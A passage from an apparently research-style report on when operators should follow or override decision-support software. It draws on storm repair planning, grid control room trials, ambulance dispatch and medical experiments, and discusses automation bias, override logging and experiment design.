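| Suggestion | 14:02, order B, A, C, with A estimated at six hours | Shows what the operator saw, and on what data |
| Edit | A moved to the top | Shows what changed |
| Reason | Troubleshooter says A needs about three hours | Separates corrected facts from value judgments |
| Time taken | Approved at 14:09, crew idle until then | Gives the cost of the review |
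| Outcome | A took 3 hours 10 minutes, B took 2 hours, C took 1 hour | Lets the utility compare the two orders |

An engineer can use the actual repair times in these entries to compare the two orders. The software's order would have resulted in about 7,755 lost customer-hours and the operator's in about 6,938, so the edit saved 817. The seven idle minutes added 209, leaving a net saving of about 608.

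Departures from software advice are easier to evaluate in repair than in bail. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, but crews eventually fix every broken line, so the utility learns each repair time whatever order it chose. It still has to guess at part of the comparison between its order and the suggested one. A road that was open at three o'clock may have been under water at noon, and the utility cannot tell from the log how long the drive would have taken then. It should therefore save road reports and crew positions along with the suggestions. It should also record how many crews were free, because the St. Louis data suggest that override rates can change with capacity even when opinions of the software do not.

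The log has to cover accepted suggestions as well as edited ones. With only a record of edits, the utility could judge whether the edits were good but couldn't find the wrong suggestions that operators accepted. Checking every accepted suggestion would be too much work after a big storm, so the utility could check a random sample.

The reason for each change is the hardest item to collect, because an operator with 40 open tickets will not write a paragraph about every one. A short menu would cover most cases: blocked access, wrong repair time, crew skills, public hazard, critical customer, other. If managers use the log to discipline people, operators will learn to choose the reason that attracts the fewest questions. NESO anonymised the engineers in its analysis, and a utility would be wise to do the same.

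Even a complete log would not make the comparison fair, because operators tend to override in difficult cases and the most experienced may get the worst districts. If several coordinators share a queue, the utility could assign tickets to them at random, which would serve the same purpose as the judges' rota. It would have to compare each coordinator's whole list of jobs rather than single tickets, because moving one job changes the wait for the rest.

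A more direct method is to decide at random whether an override takes effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with prices, in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. Managers proposed changes to the software's prices, and the researchers blocked some of them. To limit the risk to the business, they experimented only with changes that they expected to do relatively badly. A utility could not block an override that an operator had made for safety, but it could ask operators to mark changes where either order of repairs would be acceptable, and then choose between the two at random.

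All of these methods need a lot of data. If an operator's overrides turn out well 60% of the time, it takes nearly 100 overrides to be reasonably confident that the operator is doing better than a coin toss. At the judges' override rate of 18%, that means more than 500 suggestions. The judges handled about 600 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. A utility would probably have to pool data from all its operators, and perhaps from several years of storms, to learn whether overrides help. It could learn sooner which reasons for overriding tend to be right, since a report that a road is closed, for example, can be checked the same day.

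## Experiments with electricity control room operators

The main experiments with electricity control room staff concern the high-voltage grid, where operators try to keep lines and equipment within safe limits, usually before anything has failed. None of them involved repair crews or restoring power after a storm. They also did not test how operators respond to suggestions the researchers knew to be wrong, which no utility could safely do during a real storm but researchers can do in an experiment.

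Like storm-room operators reviewing repair priorities, electricity control room operators have to judge software's advice in limited time. But control room operators can usually test the advice in a grid simulator first, while storm-room operators can't use a simulator to find out whether a road is open.

### A recommender for grid contingencies

Grid operators regularly run a contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator failed. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the loss of one line would drop the voltage in part of the grid to 80% of normal. The operator has 15 minutes to deal with the threat. No nearby equipment could support the voltage, so the operator asks for an idle generator to start. If the voltage would still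 be below 92%, and no other generator is close enough to help, the operator resorts to load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built a neural network called ACAT that recommends a list of actions for such cases. They tested it in September 2021 in a replica control room, on a model grid with 118 connection points. *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2022) describes the participants as former operations engineering staff of Peak RC, a reliability coordinator.

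The detailed results come from a single participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had real-time control room experience. He solved seven scenarios both with and without the tool, over three part-days that included a training session. He never saw the same scenario twice in one day.

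The researchers scored the operator with two penalties, where lower was better. The system penalty adds up how far voltages and power flows remain outside their limits, so zero means the operator solved the problem completely. The action penalty adds up the changes the operator made, such as switching equipment or adjusting generators' output. An operator who clears an overload by moving 100 megawatts of generation gets a lower action penalty than one who moves 300, because each change costs money and adds some risk.

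### What the 57% and 83% mean

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants reduced the system penalty in 85% of scenarios. They therefore usually improved the state of the grid, but this result does not show whether the tool helped them. The two comparisons involving the tool use only the action penalty for continuous changes, such as adjustments to a generator's output.

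In the first comparison, a person with the tool had a penalty equal to or lower than that of a person without it in 57% of scenarios. That figure includes any ties, so the penalty may have been lower with the tool in fewer than 57%. In the other 43%, the person with the tool had a higher penalty because they made larger or costlier changes to the grid, though they may still have solved the problem.

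In the second comparison, a person using the tool had a lower penalty than the tool's own plan in 83% of scenarios. This figure is more relevant to human review than the 57% because it measures what a person adds to the software, rather than the reverse. The person seems to have added more in this experiment, though the tool was an early prototype and may have been easy to improve on.

Both percentages probably come from very few scenarios. Four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%, and the single-participant study also had seven scenarios. If those are the counts, the first result is no evidence of a benefit, because a tool that made no difference would do better in at least four of seven scenarios half the time, ignoring ties. The second result is a little stronger, since five or more out of six would happen by chance about one time in nine.

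The single participant's results suggest some reasons why penalties can rise when the tool is available. The table shows his first attempt without the tool and his attempt with it. The action penalty in the table includes both switching and continuous changes.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Action penalty without tool | Action penalty with tool | Minutes without tool | Minutes with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
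| High voltage, north | Easy | 2 | 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| High voltage, west | Easy | 77 | 296 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Overloaded lines, west | Easy | 568 | 491 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Overload, south | Medium | 369 | 182 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, north | Medium | 448 | 592 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Voltage collapse, west | Medium | 203 | 370 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | 565 | 876 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

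The operator's penalty was higher with the tool in four scenarios, but bad advice is not the obvious cause in any of them. In the western high-voltage scenario, his penalty was 296 with the tool and the same on a second attempt without it. He tried the other three with the tool first, when he knew the grid less well, although Wenskovitch and colleagues found no overall link between penalties and trial order.

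In the western voltage-collapse scenario, one operator worked out a plan on the practice screen that cleared every violation, but then skipped one step on the simulated live grid because he was confident he didn't need it. The remaining violations scored 79, worse than the 46 without the tool.

In the hardest scenario, the ordinary analysis software failed to find a solution, so the operator had only the manual in one trial and both the manual and the tool in the other. He left a very small violation without the tool and removed every violation with it, but his action penalty was 55% higher with the tool. An operator facing a possible blackout might well accept the higher penalty.

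The tool looked most useful for the southern overload, where the penalty halved. But the operator took twice as long, just over 15 minutes, and the manual allows only 15 minutes for correcting the most serious voltage problems. He also scored 285 on a repeat without the tool, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Why the engineer set the advice aside

In the trials "with the tool", the engineer could see the recommendation but did not have to follow it, and he often ignored it. The scores therefore compare having advice available with not having it, and provide little evidence of what would have happened if he had followed it.

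The operator gave several reasons for ignoring the tool. It recommended load shedding too often, while he solved every scenario without cutting off any customers. It never suggested starting an idle power plant or switching a line, both standard measures. It also identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. He said that interpreting a recommendation took longer than solving the problem himself.

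On a five-point scale, his average trust in the tool was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. In his first scenario, he rated the tool about as reliable and competent as the procedures, but the tool's ratings fell quickly.

The operator lost confidence in the tool soon after seeing its advice, but rejecting that advice was probably appropriate reliance rather than algorithm aversion. The tool's plan would have cut off customers unnecessarily, so it was worse than his own solution. A repair tool could lose an operator's trust in much the same way if it listed jobs by ticket number and never offered a temporary generator as an option.

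The evidence on workload is mixed. The time between heartbeats varies less when people concentrate hard, and by this measure the engineer worked harder with the tool in three scenarios and less hard in one, the southern overload. In questionnaires, he reported almost no difference overall, but he rated the southern overload as taking more effort with the tool.

### Several plans in place of one suggestion

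TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has taken a different approach with GridOptions, the tool mentioned earlier that gives operators the case for and against several switching plans. It looks for lines that will become overloaded in the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, set out how operators use it:

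1. The operator chooses a day and a forecast, and looks at what will happen under the default plan.
2. A table shows the hours with overloads, and a more detailed one shows which lines are affected and how badly.
3. The operator brings up the alternative plans, compares them and picks the best.
4. The operator checks the line loads under that plan and opens a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to change.

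The researchers argue that offering several plans makes operators less likely to rely on the software too much or too little. This is plausible, because an operator who has to compare plans can't simply press "accept", and one who dislikes the first plan can choose another without abandoning the software. But the researchers did not compare GridOptions with a version that made a single suggestion, so the benefit is still an assumption.

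The same approach could work for repair priorities. In the earlier three-job example, where A is estimated at six hours and C includes a hospital, the software could show the operator three orders:

| Order | Customer-hours lost | Hospital's wait |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 11,410 | 9 hours |
| B, C, A | 12,070 | 3 hours |
| C, B, A | 12,390 | 1 hour |

An operator who saw only the first order would have to notice the hospital's long wait and work out an alternative. With all three orders on the screen, the operator can see that moving the hospital up one place adds 660 customer-hours of outage and shortens its wait by six hours. Moving it to the top adds another 320 customer-hours and shortens its wait by two more hours.

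Showing several options helps much less when the data are wrong. If A actually needs three hours, the best order is A, B, C, which is not in the table. All three options rest on the same mistaken estimate, so the operator could compare them carefully and still choose a poor one. The same problem arises when all three plans send a crew down a flooded road.

Comparing plans also takes time. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, watched operators think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room. They concluded that how many plans the software should offer depends on how soon the operator has to act. A day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain and there is plenty of time, they propose a set of plans for each weather scenario. For an unplanned outage, they propose that the operator limit the search, for instance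 to one region and five minutes of computing, so that the software can quickly produce a single plan to carry out. The researchers have not yet tested these proposals in a trial.

The scheme assumes that uncertainty falls as time runs out, as it does with a weather forecast. But in the first hours of a storm, the operator has little time and knows little about the damage, because inspectors have barely started. Operators might reasonably use a single suggestion for a crew that is free now and several options for ordering the later jobs, since there is time to compare those properly.

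### What TenneT's evaluation measured

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the evaluation, one at a time, in the control room. Each did 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded whether they succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed. The average score was 90 out of 100. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed.

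These tasks tested whether the operators could navigate the tool. An operator could score 100 and still choose a poor plan for the grid, because the score did not measure how good the plan was.

The trust score averaged 69 out of 100. Its questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision tools generally and willingness to use them in daily work. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them but positive about their potential.

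The researchers measured workload and usability with only three of the eight operators. They chose two who had done very well on the tasks and one who had done less well, to see whether this made a difference. These operators used the tool freely on a few broader tasks and then filled in questionnaires, giving it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. The zero workload score suggests that the tasks were easy for people who already knew the tool, but it is a poor guide to how hard they would find it while several lines were failing and calls were coming in.

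In the recordings of these sessions, the operators followed the expected steps almost exactly, but sometimes skipped the final look at the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the plan would use. Experienced people work this way, and it saves time, but an operator who skips this check could miss an unusual switching action in the plan.

The evaluation can't distinguish between these possibilities because the operators never received a poor suggestion. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and say further tests could examine whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with one. They also note that people with less trust, or under more stress, might behave differently. The evaluation shows that the operators could use GridOptions and liked it, but it didn't test whether they would notice when the tool was wrong.

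### Students in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment in process control, where operators supervise industrial plants. The 47 participants, who were graduate students in chemical engineering, not working operators, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had procedures on the screen, and the other had the same procedures plus an AI suggestion box. The published group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48, one more than the stated total.

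Each participant handled three faults, in scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. One part of the software identified the likely fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and another calculated an exact setting for the controls. If that setting fell outside the range that the first part gave as reasonable, the participant saw only the range. The participant then made the change by hand. A repair tool could similarly show a range of repair times when its two estimates conflict.

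The group with AI reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and followed the correct procedure more accurately. But the consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group reported a lower workload and had lower scores for situational awareness, which is how well a person understands what is happening and what will happen next. These lower scores contradict the paper's abstract, which says that awareness increased.

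In the third scenario, which brought a flood of alarms, the AI group's accuracy fell and their reported workload rose. Abbas and colleagues observed that participants found it difficult to follow the suggestions precisely, and they propose either letting the software act by itself in such conditions or leaving the problem to the operator. This is probably the experiment's most relevant result for a storm room, because advice that saves time on a quiet day may add to operators' workload in a crisis.

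This experiment also did not test whether people reject bad suggestions, because the researchers treated the AI's control settings as the best possible and counted any departure from them as an error. Larger departures were associated with slower recoveries.

One participant mostly followed the on-screen procedures and failed to control the plant, but gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed the AI's advice. The researchers suspect the first participant thought that advice would have helped them do better. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for recording what people do.

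The researchers also trained a model to predict who would fail during the alarm flood, using the plant's data and the participant's actions. It was 95.8% accurate and often predicted failure well in advance. A utility could use a similar model to send help to an overloaded operator, but would have to train the model on its own staff.

An older experiment with 32 graduate students found larger benefits. According to Abbas and colleagues, a 2012 study by Hsieh and others tested software that helps nuclear plant operators identify the right emergency procedure. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25%. A choice of procedure is easier to score than a repair order because the experimenters know which procedure is correct.

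### Trials expected from AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, is preparing a more systematic set of tests for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. It helped fund TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions with eight operators, which is the project's closest equivalent to a published operator trial.

*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a project report from the EU research service CORDIS, covers the year to September 2025. It describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and protocols for assessing operators' trust and workload, but contains no results from trials with operators. In *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, gave April 2026 as the planned date for combining the software components on a machine at RTE, the French transmission company. He presented no operator results either,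 so there are no 2026 figures to compare with TenneT's.

The project has also built software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures during a test. It could use this software to test whether an operator notices when the AI's information no longer matches the real state of the grid. Such a test would be much closer to storm conditions than anything in the GridOptions evaluation.

### From a quiet control room to a storm

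A small study with experts is a good way to find faults in a tool. One engineer found that ACAT used numbers where operators use names, and more engineers would mostly have repeated the complaint. A utility could test a repair-ranking tool this way in an afternoon, before paying for a larger trial.

Estimating how often operators make mistakes takes far more people than TenneT tested. None of its eight operators failed a task, but even if 31% of operators would fail, a group of eight would all succeed about one time in 20. This uncertainty matters less to TenneT, whose eight operators were the tool's only users at the time, than to another company that wants to know how its own staff would do.

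Researchers would need many wrong suggestions to test whether operators catch more errors when they see several plans instead of one. Suppose operators catch 60% of wrong suggestions when they see one plan and 80% when they see several. An experiment would need about 80 wrong suggestions under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If eight operators shared the work and one suggestion in ten was wrong, as in a fairly good tool, each operator would have to review 200 suggestions to encounter 20 wrong ones. At ten minutes per suggestion, this would take each operator about 33 hours. The experiment would actually need more time than this because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Several utilities could share the work as part of their regular storm training.

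The calm conditions are harder to correct for, because stress could change the results in either direction. A tired operator with 40 open tickets might accept suggestions without checking them, or might ignore the tool because reading its output takes too long. The PNNL engineer thought operators would have no time in an emergency to convert the tool's numbers into names. Of these experiments, only the chemical plant one deliberately overloaded its participants, who were students.

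The sessions were also too short to show how habits form. An operator may check every suggestion in the first storm and very few in the fifth, or may learn which kinds of suggestion need checking. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the software.

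They propose a design that could separate these effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones shows whether people get better or worse at using the advice. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether the former users' own skills have faded. A utility would want to know this before a storm takes down its computer network.

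An experiment on repair priorities could combine this design with records of past storms. Operators in a training room would receive the tickets and radio reports as they originally arrived. Researchers would occasionally alter the software's suggestion, for instance by giving a job the wrong repair time while a troubleshooter's message gives the right one. They could count the wrong suggestions each operator caught and the good ones each operator rejected, and time each decision. PNNL's manual could support a similar exercise for the transmission grid, because it contains a step-by-step procedure for restoring power after a complete blackout.

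## Experiments on when people follow or reject advice from software

Researchers in medicine, business and aviation have tested how people respond to advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice or by randomly choosing who sees any. Control rooms lack such experiments, and hardly any of the existing work involves storms or repair crews. The closest match is research on ambulance dispatchers, who also choose which of several waiting people gets the next free crew.

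People rely too much on automated advice in some studies and avoid it in others. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found conditions in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. A study by Castelo and others in the same year found more aversion on subjective tasks, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). The same operator might therefore trust software to estimate driving times but not to decide whether a nursing home matters more than a school.

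### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Dispatchers in two Swedish regions sometimes have to choose which of several waiting low-priority patients should get the only free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 of these decisions made between 2021 and 2024. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients, and software calculated a risk score for each from the notes taken during the emergency call. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score. In the rest, the software stored the scores and showed nothing. In both groups, before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

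The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst, or if the patients tied.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers who saw no marking | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers who saw the marking | 68.3% |
| By following the marking every time (calculated) | 72.2% |

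Seeing the marking raised the share of cases in which dispatchers sent the ambulance to the highest-scoring patient from 54% to 81%. The improvement in correct decisions was smaller and only just statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to estimate missing vital signs can make it non-significant. The marking may also have saved time, since the median wait between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

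The dispatchers' overrides seem to have made decisions less accurate on average. Dispatchers departed from the software's marking in 19% of cases, and always following it would have raised the share of correct decisions by 3.9 percentage points. In the cases they overrode, the software's choice would therefore have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

This resembles the result for bail judges, but the trial excluded some of the best reasons to override. The researchers told dispatchers to leave out any case in which the decision was affected by the patients' locations or by conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. In a storm, locations and conditions at the scene are much of the information that an operator has and the software lacks, so the Swedish result, like the bail one, is only weak evidence against overrides based on a field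 report.

Few trials have tested software advice on decisions similar to repair decisions, such as emergency dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, found five studies of software for dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomised trial.

### Time pressure and workload

People seem to rely more on software when they are busy, at least on simple tasks. In a laboratory experiment, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (*Algorithm Reliance*, 2026) varied the workload and the quality of the advice. Roughly 400 participants (University of Michigan, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*) recommended jokes to customers. They were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good.

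The advice made participants faster only when the algorithm was good and the workload was heavy. Deciding whether to trust a suggestion takes time, which can cancel out the time the suggestion saves. Participants working under both conditions became especially quick in the later rounds, as they increasingly accepted the advice by default. The extra speed might help a storm centre, but its operators would also be less likely to notice the first bad suggestion after a long run of good ones.

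*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people advice at the start with showing it only after they had given their own answer. Without time pressure, results were similar. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker but followed more of the wrong advice, while overall accuracy was about the same. In one comparison, people took 43 seconds when the advice came first and 66 when it came second.

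Participants who relied too much on the advice in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten. If the same is true of operators, a utility could use a short drill to find who needs practice at checking suggestions. Asking every operator to rank the jobs before seeing the software's list would be harder to justify in a storm because it takes extra time.

Time pressure had a smaller effect on medical experts in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on reading pathology samples. Their average reliance on the AI's advice (0 for ignoring it, 1 for adopting it completely) rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one, based on 280 estimates in each condition.

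*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), by contrast, examined records of real ambulance work and found that dispatchers used an automatic vehicle assignment system less when the emergency was more complex. The study was observational, so the complex emergencies may also have differed in other ways. The dispatchers may have been right to choose vehicles by hand.

The results probably differ because the work was hard in different ways. Snyder and colleagues' participants had more customers to serve, but each customer was no more complicated. In a complex emergency, the dispatcher may know something the system leaves out. A storm brings both kinds of difficulty, so operators might accept suggestions for the many routine jobs with little checking, and take over manually when a job involves a hospital, a flooded road and two other companies.

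### After a visible error

Dietvorst and colleagues' result does not hold everywhere. Logg and colleagues describe research from the 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a person. They kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes. The type of task may explain the difference, because a mistake can be more obvious in a forecast than in an argument that sounds convincing.

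In repair work, the software's errors are much easier to see than its successes. When it sends a crew to a flooded road, the operator hears about it within minutes. When it saves a crew 20 miles of driving, the operator may never know, because no one drove the longer route. After a day of radio reports, an operator could reasonably conclude that a good tool was a poor one. People also often scrutinize AI failures more harshly than human errors when the stakes are high, because they expect the technology to be accurate, according to research cited in *To run or not to run*, a study of disaster alerts.

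Frequent false alarms give people a better reason to ignore software. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests in the group with alerts and 90.5% in the group without, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 22 of the 318 arrests in the group with alerts.

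But 82% of the alerts in that group were false. Acting on all of them would have sent roughly 28 more ambulances out with lights and sirens for each additional arrest recognised. The dispatchers were already good at the task, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added less than ten percentage points.

The two ambulance trials set different tasks, which may help explain why dispatchers followed the software so much more in Sweden. The Swedish dispatchers were choosing which of several patients, all of whom needed an ambulance, would get the available one. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who followed an alert could send an emergency crew to someone who was not in cardiac arrest. A repair ranking resembles the Swedish tool because the crew will go somewhere in any case, while a warning that a wire may be down across a road resembles the Copenhagen alert. If one program gave both rankings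 and warnings, operators might follow the rankings and ignore the warnings, so a utility should count how often they follow each.

### Experience and expertise

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

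| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results support Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts and show how much experience can help. Seeing ten correct suggestions first may have made the radiologists less careful. A utility would create similar conditions if it introduced a ranking tool in mild weather, when the data are good and the tool is nearly always right, and then relied on it in the first major storm.

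*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. Showing application readers a more favourable score from software did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when prediction models disagreed substantially about the applicant.

The two experiments measured different things. A reader who agrees with a suggested mammogram grade has finished the task, whereas an admissions score is one item in a file of essays, marks and references, and the admissions reader still has to make the decision. A repair ranking is more like the mammogram grade, because an operator can accept it without doing anything more. If the screen showed only the facts behind each job, such as customers, repair time and road access, the operator would have to do more work but might be harder to mislead.

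Virginia Commonwealth University reports that its researcher Christopher Whyte recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from four countries for a simulation in which a foreign government interfered in an election. In a research note on decision-makers in the United States, Whyte (2025) describes wariness and a reluctance to be assertive when AI tools were involved. Setting repair priorities is a very different task, but a similar reluctance in a storm centre would make operators slow to override a ranking they had good reason to doubt.

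Adding a second reviewer may not help much. *Check the box!*, a paper on software that preselects job candidates, summarises older flight-simulator experiments in which two-person crews showed as much automation bias as people working alone. People who were responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less of it. People whom the researchers had told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system also showed less than a control group. For a storm centre, this would suggest giving one named person responsibility for the result and time to check before paying for a second reviewer.

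### Explanations and confidence figures

The Swedish trial also tested using colour to show the model's confidence that one patient was at higher risk, with red markings for fairly high confidence and orange for lower confidence. The marked patient was the right choice in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed the two colours at almost the same rate, 81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange.

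If the dispatchers had followed every red marking and kept their own decisions in the orange cases, 71.8% of their decisions would have been correct. Following every marking would have been only slightly better, so most of the harm from overrides came from rejecting high-confidence suggestions. The colours do not include instructions for operators, but a storm centre could add a rule. For example, an operator might need a specific fact to override a high-confidence suggestion but could use general judgment on the others. The Swedish trial had no such rule, so the effect of a rule on people's behaviour is unknown.

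*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining AI recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it shows the operator what to check. An operator who reads "Ranked first because it serves 900 customers and needs two hours; no field report yet" knows to phone someone about the repair time. A confidently worded paragraph about balancing urgency and efficiency might persuade the operator without giving them any useful information.

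*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) reports discussions with dispatchers who send specialist medical teams to the most serious emergencies. They were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest dispatches directly, and thought oversight would be meaningful only if the reviewer had seen the information from the call. At a minimum, they wanted to see the algorithm's reasoning and evidence, including whether the information came from a patient, a bystander or a paramedic. The Copenhagen program did not explain its alerts, but the trial cannot show whether explanations would have changed how dispatchers responded.

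Software can give people information without recommending an action, but a recommendation can be useful in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers from six US-style health systems made decisions about trauma patients in an online experiment. They were more likely to decide correctly when they had both an AI summary and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. Their opinions of the recommendations were sharply divided.

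The same experiment suggests a tradeoff between giving a recommendation early and basing it on more information. This tradeoff also applies to repair rankings after a storm, since the earliest ones are based partly on guesses about the damage.

### Freedom to adjust the advice

People are more willing to use software if they can overrule it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* with 300 participants, who played a game where two sellers compete for the same customers. One group of 100 set their own prices. Another could hand all pricing to an algorithm for the length of a game, and a third could ask for recommended prices and change them. On average, 53% chose the algorithm when they had to give up control, and 82% chose it when they could change its prices.

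Participants who chose the algorithm often changed its recommendations when they were allowed to. In simulations before the experiment, the algorithm had learned to keep prices high by charging the most profitable price and briefly punishing a rival who undercut it. It could have sustained a price of 4 if both sellers had followed it. The average price in the group that could change the recommendations was about 2.2, compared with 2.8 in the group with no algorithm.

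The comparison is limited because repair crews have no rival to undercut and because participants in the game could ask for recommendations for free. Still, the experiment shows why a utility should not treat a high adoption rate as proof that operators get the full benefit of a tool. The recommended prices worked as a sequence, much as crew assignments do, so changing one step could make the rest less effective.

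The size of a change may also affect whether it helps. In a 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, Fildes and others found that small adjustments to the software's forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. This may be because people make large changes when they know something important and small ones out of habit. If operators behave the same way, a utility could benefit from discouraging small changes to the repair order while making it easy to move a job far up or down the list when the operator gives a reason.

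### Testing whether people and software do better together

Utilities could copy the design of an experiment on stock ordering. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play a game in which they repeatedly ordered a product without knowing future demand. A conventional optimiser recommended how much to order, on the assumption that demand was steady and every delivery would arrive. In some games, a language model also recommended an amount and explained why. Each participant was due to play one game under each of three arrangements.

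| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the optimiser's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the optimiser's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with nothing left over. People did best when they saw both recommendations and made every decision themselves. Giving the language model occasional guidance worked less well, though Baek and colleagues say stronger models or a better way of giving guidance could change this.

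Combining a person with software is worthwhile only if the two together do better than either would alone. Operators can improve with a tool and still do worse than the tool would without them. For each game, Baek and colleagues took the higher of the average scores for the person alone and the software alone, which came to 0.484 overall. The combined score was 0.050 higher, a gain of about 10%. The "person alone" still had the optimiser's recommendation, so the test measures what the language model added to ordinary practice, not what people can do unaided.

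An average can also make teamwork between people and software look better than it is. Suppose half of a group of operators score 40 without software and half score 60, while the software alone scores 50. With the software available, the weaker operators copy it and score 50, and the stronger ones ignore it and score 60. The group now averages 55, higher than the 50 that the operators and the software each averaged alone. Yet no operator has scored higher than the better of their own unaided score and the software's score.

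It is hard to measure how many people benefit from a language model's advice because nobody can play the same game twice with a fresh mind. Baek and colleagues partly solve this by comparing groups. For each person playing without the model, they take the better of that person's score and the model's own score. Suppose 80% of these figures are 55 or lower, but only 40% of people with the model's advice score 55 or lower. Then at least 40% of people must do better with the advice than either they or the model would alone. The researchers look for the score at which this gap is widest.

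Their estimates of the minimum share who benefited were 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. The first estimate is convincing, but the other two are less so. Each group had only about 21 people, and the method picks the widest gap, so it nearly always finds one. Even if the advice made no difference, a gap of 30 points could appear roughly one time in seven. The average gain was clearly above zero only in the first game.

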